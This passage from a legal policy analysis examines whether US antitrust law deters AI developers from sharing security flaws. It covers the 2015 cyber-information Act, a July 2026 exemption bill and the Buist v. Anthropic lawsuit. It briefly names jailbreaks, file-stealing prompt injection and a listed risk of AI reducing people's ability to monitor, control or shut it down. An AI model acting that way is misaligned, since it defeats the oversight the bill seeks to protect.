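The Act protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of security vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls are measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a computer system or its information. The Act also protects the exchange of "defensive measures", which would include many fixes.

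Many AI flaws fit these definitions. ShadowMQ let strangers run code on a server, and the image leak and Comment and Control exposed confidential data, so a warning about any of them would probably qualify.

A jailbreak that makes a chatbot give directions for a weapon is harder to fit under the Act, because it defeats a safeguard without exposing anyone's data, altering the system or stopping it from working. The Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, and a court might put many jailbreaks in that category.

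Commentators disagree about what the Act covers. Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that it already covers relevant research shared between frontier developers, but would prefer Congress to add an explicit AI exemption. Just Security maintains that the Act deals with traditional cybersecurity and does not cover current AI risks. Its examples of these risks are mostly weapons, the copying of models and loss of control over AI. Even if it is right about those, the Act could still cover a prompt injection that steals files. No court appears to have ruled on these questions.

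### The withdrawn guidelines

Companies lost another source of reassurance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines, published in 2000, explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. According to Felstead, the agencies withdrew them because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

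The agencies have since asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. Just Security lists several organisations and scholars that urged the agencies to cover AI security, including RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center. The agencies had issued no such guidance when the article appeared, which was after the bill was introduced in July 2026.

A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that both often take months, too long when a flaw needs an urgent response. But an exchange could ask once about its general rules and then send each warning under them, so a slow answer would delay only the start of the exchange.

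### Whether fear of the law keeps developers quiet

The evidence that antitrust law deters developers comes mostly from developers and from people who want to change the law. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns, and that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers off the record. It also quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious legal teams would not let ordinary employees cooperate much with counterparts at rival companies.

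These accounts are plausible. Lawyers may get blamed if a warning leads to a lawsuit, but rarely for a warning that nobody sent. A start-up may not have a lawyer who can review the question. But the accounts concern safety cooperation in general, and none identifies a flaw that a developer kept from its rivals because of antitrust law.

The experience of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) suggests that antitrust law slows the sharing of flaws but doesn't prevent it. Members spent a year working out the scope and legal protections of their agreement, and have since shared information about flaws under it. Antitrust law also can't explain why at least five Google products had the image leak, since colleagues at one company are free to warn each other.

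The best-documented case of antitrust law deterring developers from sharing information concerns distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. US developers accuse Chinese companies of using their services deceptively to do this on a large scale. Several developers face this threat, but it is not a shared flaw that engineers can fix in each product.

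In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. Ten days later, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the arrangement. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said the department monitors such matters in AI, but that he was open to "creative solutions".

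In June, the FMF's director told a House subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export control law, particularly about distillation (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He declined to advocate any specific policy. Just Security quotes stronger remarks from him, that FMF members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

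Bloomberg's report and Meserole's remarks are compatible, because helping each other detect distillation is legally safer for developers than acting together to stop it. Suppose OpenAI notices thousands of accounts extracting answers from ChatGPT. If it tells Anthropic how to recognise them, the message resembles an ordinary threat warning. If the two companies agree to refuse service to the same customers, a court might see a boycott. If they agree to temporarily keep their newest models away from most customers, they are restricting output. Developers can repair a flaw their models have in common without either kind of agreement, so their caution over distillation is weak evidence that they are afraid to tell each other about flaws.

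### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, one senator and one House member from each party introduced a bill that would create an antitrust exemption for AI. Senator Schiff's office argues in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) that current law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for AI threats.

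The Senate text, by Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, applies only to six listed risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, copies or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
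- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes, or that serves one of the four countries.

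The central clause would let companies exchange information or assistance about a listed risk if they act in good faith and exclusively to protect against it. "Exclusively" here allows other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of the exchange. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so companies could share fixes as well as warnings. A company that receives information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses.

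Another clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce a listed risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the proposed restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a product was late. The July bill expressly protects the agreement itself, whereas similar wording that Latta had offered earlier in the House, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay.

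The remaining clauses limit the exemption. The clause on exchanging information does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Private plaintiffs could still sue over anything outside the exemption. The exemption would not prevent a lawsuit, because a company relying on it would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the required purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

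The bill would do little about most of the shared flaws described so far. For example, an ordinary criminal who steals a chatbot conversation creates none of the six risks. The table applies the wording of the 2015 Act and the bill to several examples, though a court might read either differently.

| Information or agreement | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| A server that runs an attacker's code (ShadowMQ) | Very probably covered | Only if it creates a listed risk |
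| Stolen conversations or keys (the image leak, Comment and Control) | Probably covered | Only if they create a listed risk |
| A jailbreak that gives substantial help with a biological weapon | Doubtful | Covered |
| A jailbreak that produces insults | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Signs that a company under Chinese state control is copying a model | Disputed | Covered if the threat to national security is significant |
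| An agreement to delay a release | Not covered | Covered for listed risks, after notice |

For ordinary flaws, a lasting renewal of the 2015 Act would therefore matter more than the new bill. The bill would help most with dangerous jailbreaks, which the FMF's exchange already covers. It would also extend legal protection to start-ups outside the FMF. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

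### The case against an exemption

The political argument changed in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together and for antitrust permission to do so. Several prominent objections to an antitrust exemption were aimed at that request, not at proposals for sharing flaws.

On 15 September Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate.

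AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

Antitrust law is a strong objection to letting the largest developers decide together how fast to release products. If they all slow down, none loses customers to the others, and buyers have to wait. Warning a competitor about a flaw, by contrast, helps it improve its product.

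An exchange for information about security flaws could still harm competition if large companies shared warnings only with each other. A start-up outside the exchange would learn of each flaw later, so its product would stay vulnerable longer and customers would have a reason to avoid it. Opening the exchange to more companies would reduce this risk.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most resisted a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies, though it does not give the number who took each view.

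The panellists gave several reasons. One thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, though it might help if the agencies answered companies' requests promptly. The same panellist recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another said agencies can revise or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. At least one panellist was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without one.

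Guidance would work better for sharing flaws than for agreed slowdowns. The agencies could issue a short statement that they regard sharing technical warnings and fixes as lawful, much as they did in 2014. The statement would not bind private plaintiffs, but they would struggle to show that customers lost anything because one company helped another repair its product. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

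### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action over the proposed slowdown, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They also claim that the slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' services, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

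The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

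The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The companies could answer that each decided separately, or that they discussed safety without agreeing to slow anything down. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

A victory for the plaintiffs would not make it illegal to warn a rival about a flaw, since their claim depends on an agreement to hold back products. But the lawsuit could make developers' lawyers more cautious. In the complaint, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. A lawyer who reads it may conclude that even asking the government for permission is dangerous, and may want to review every message to a competitor, including reports of flaws.
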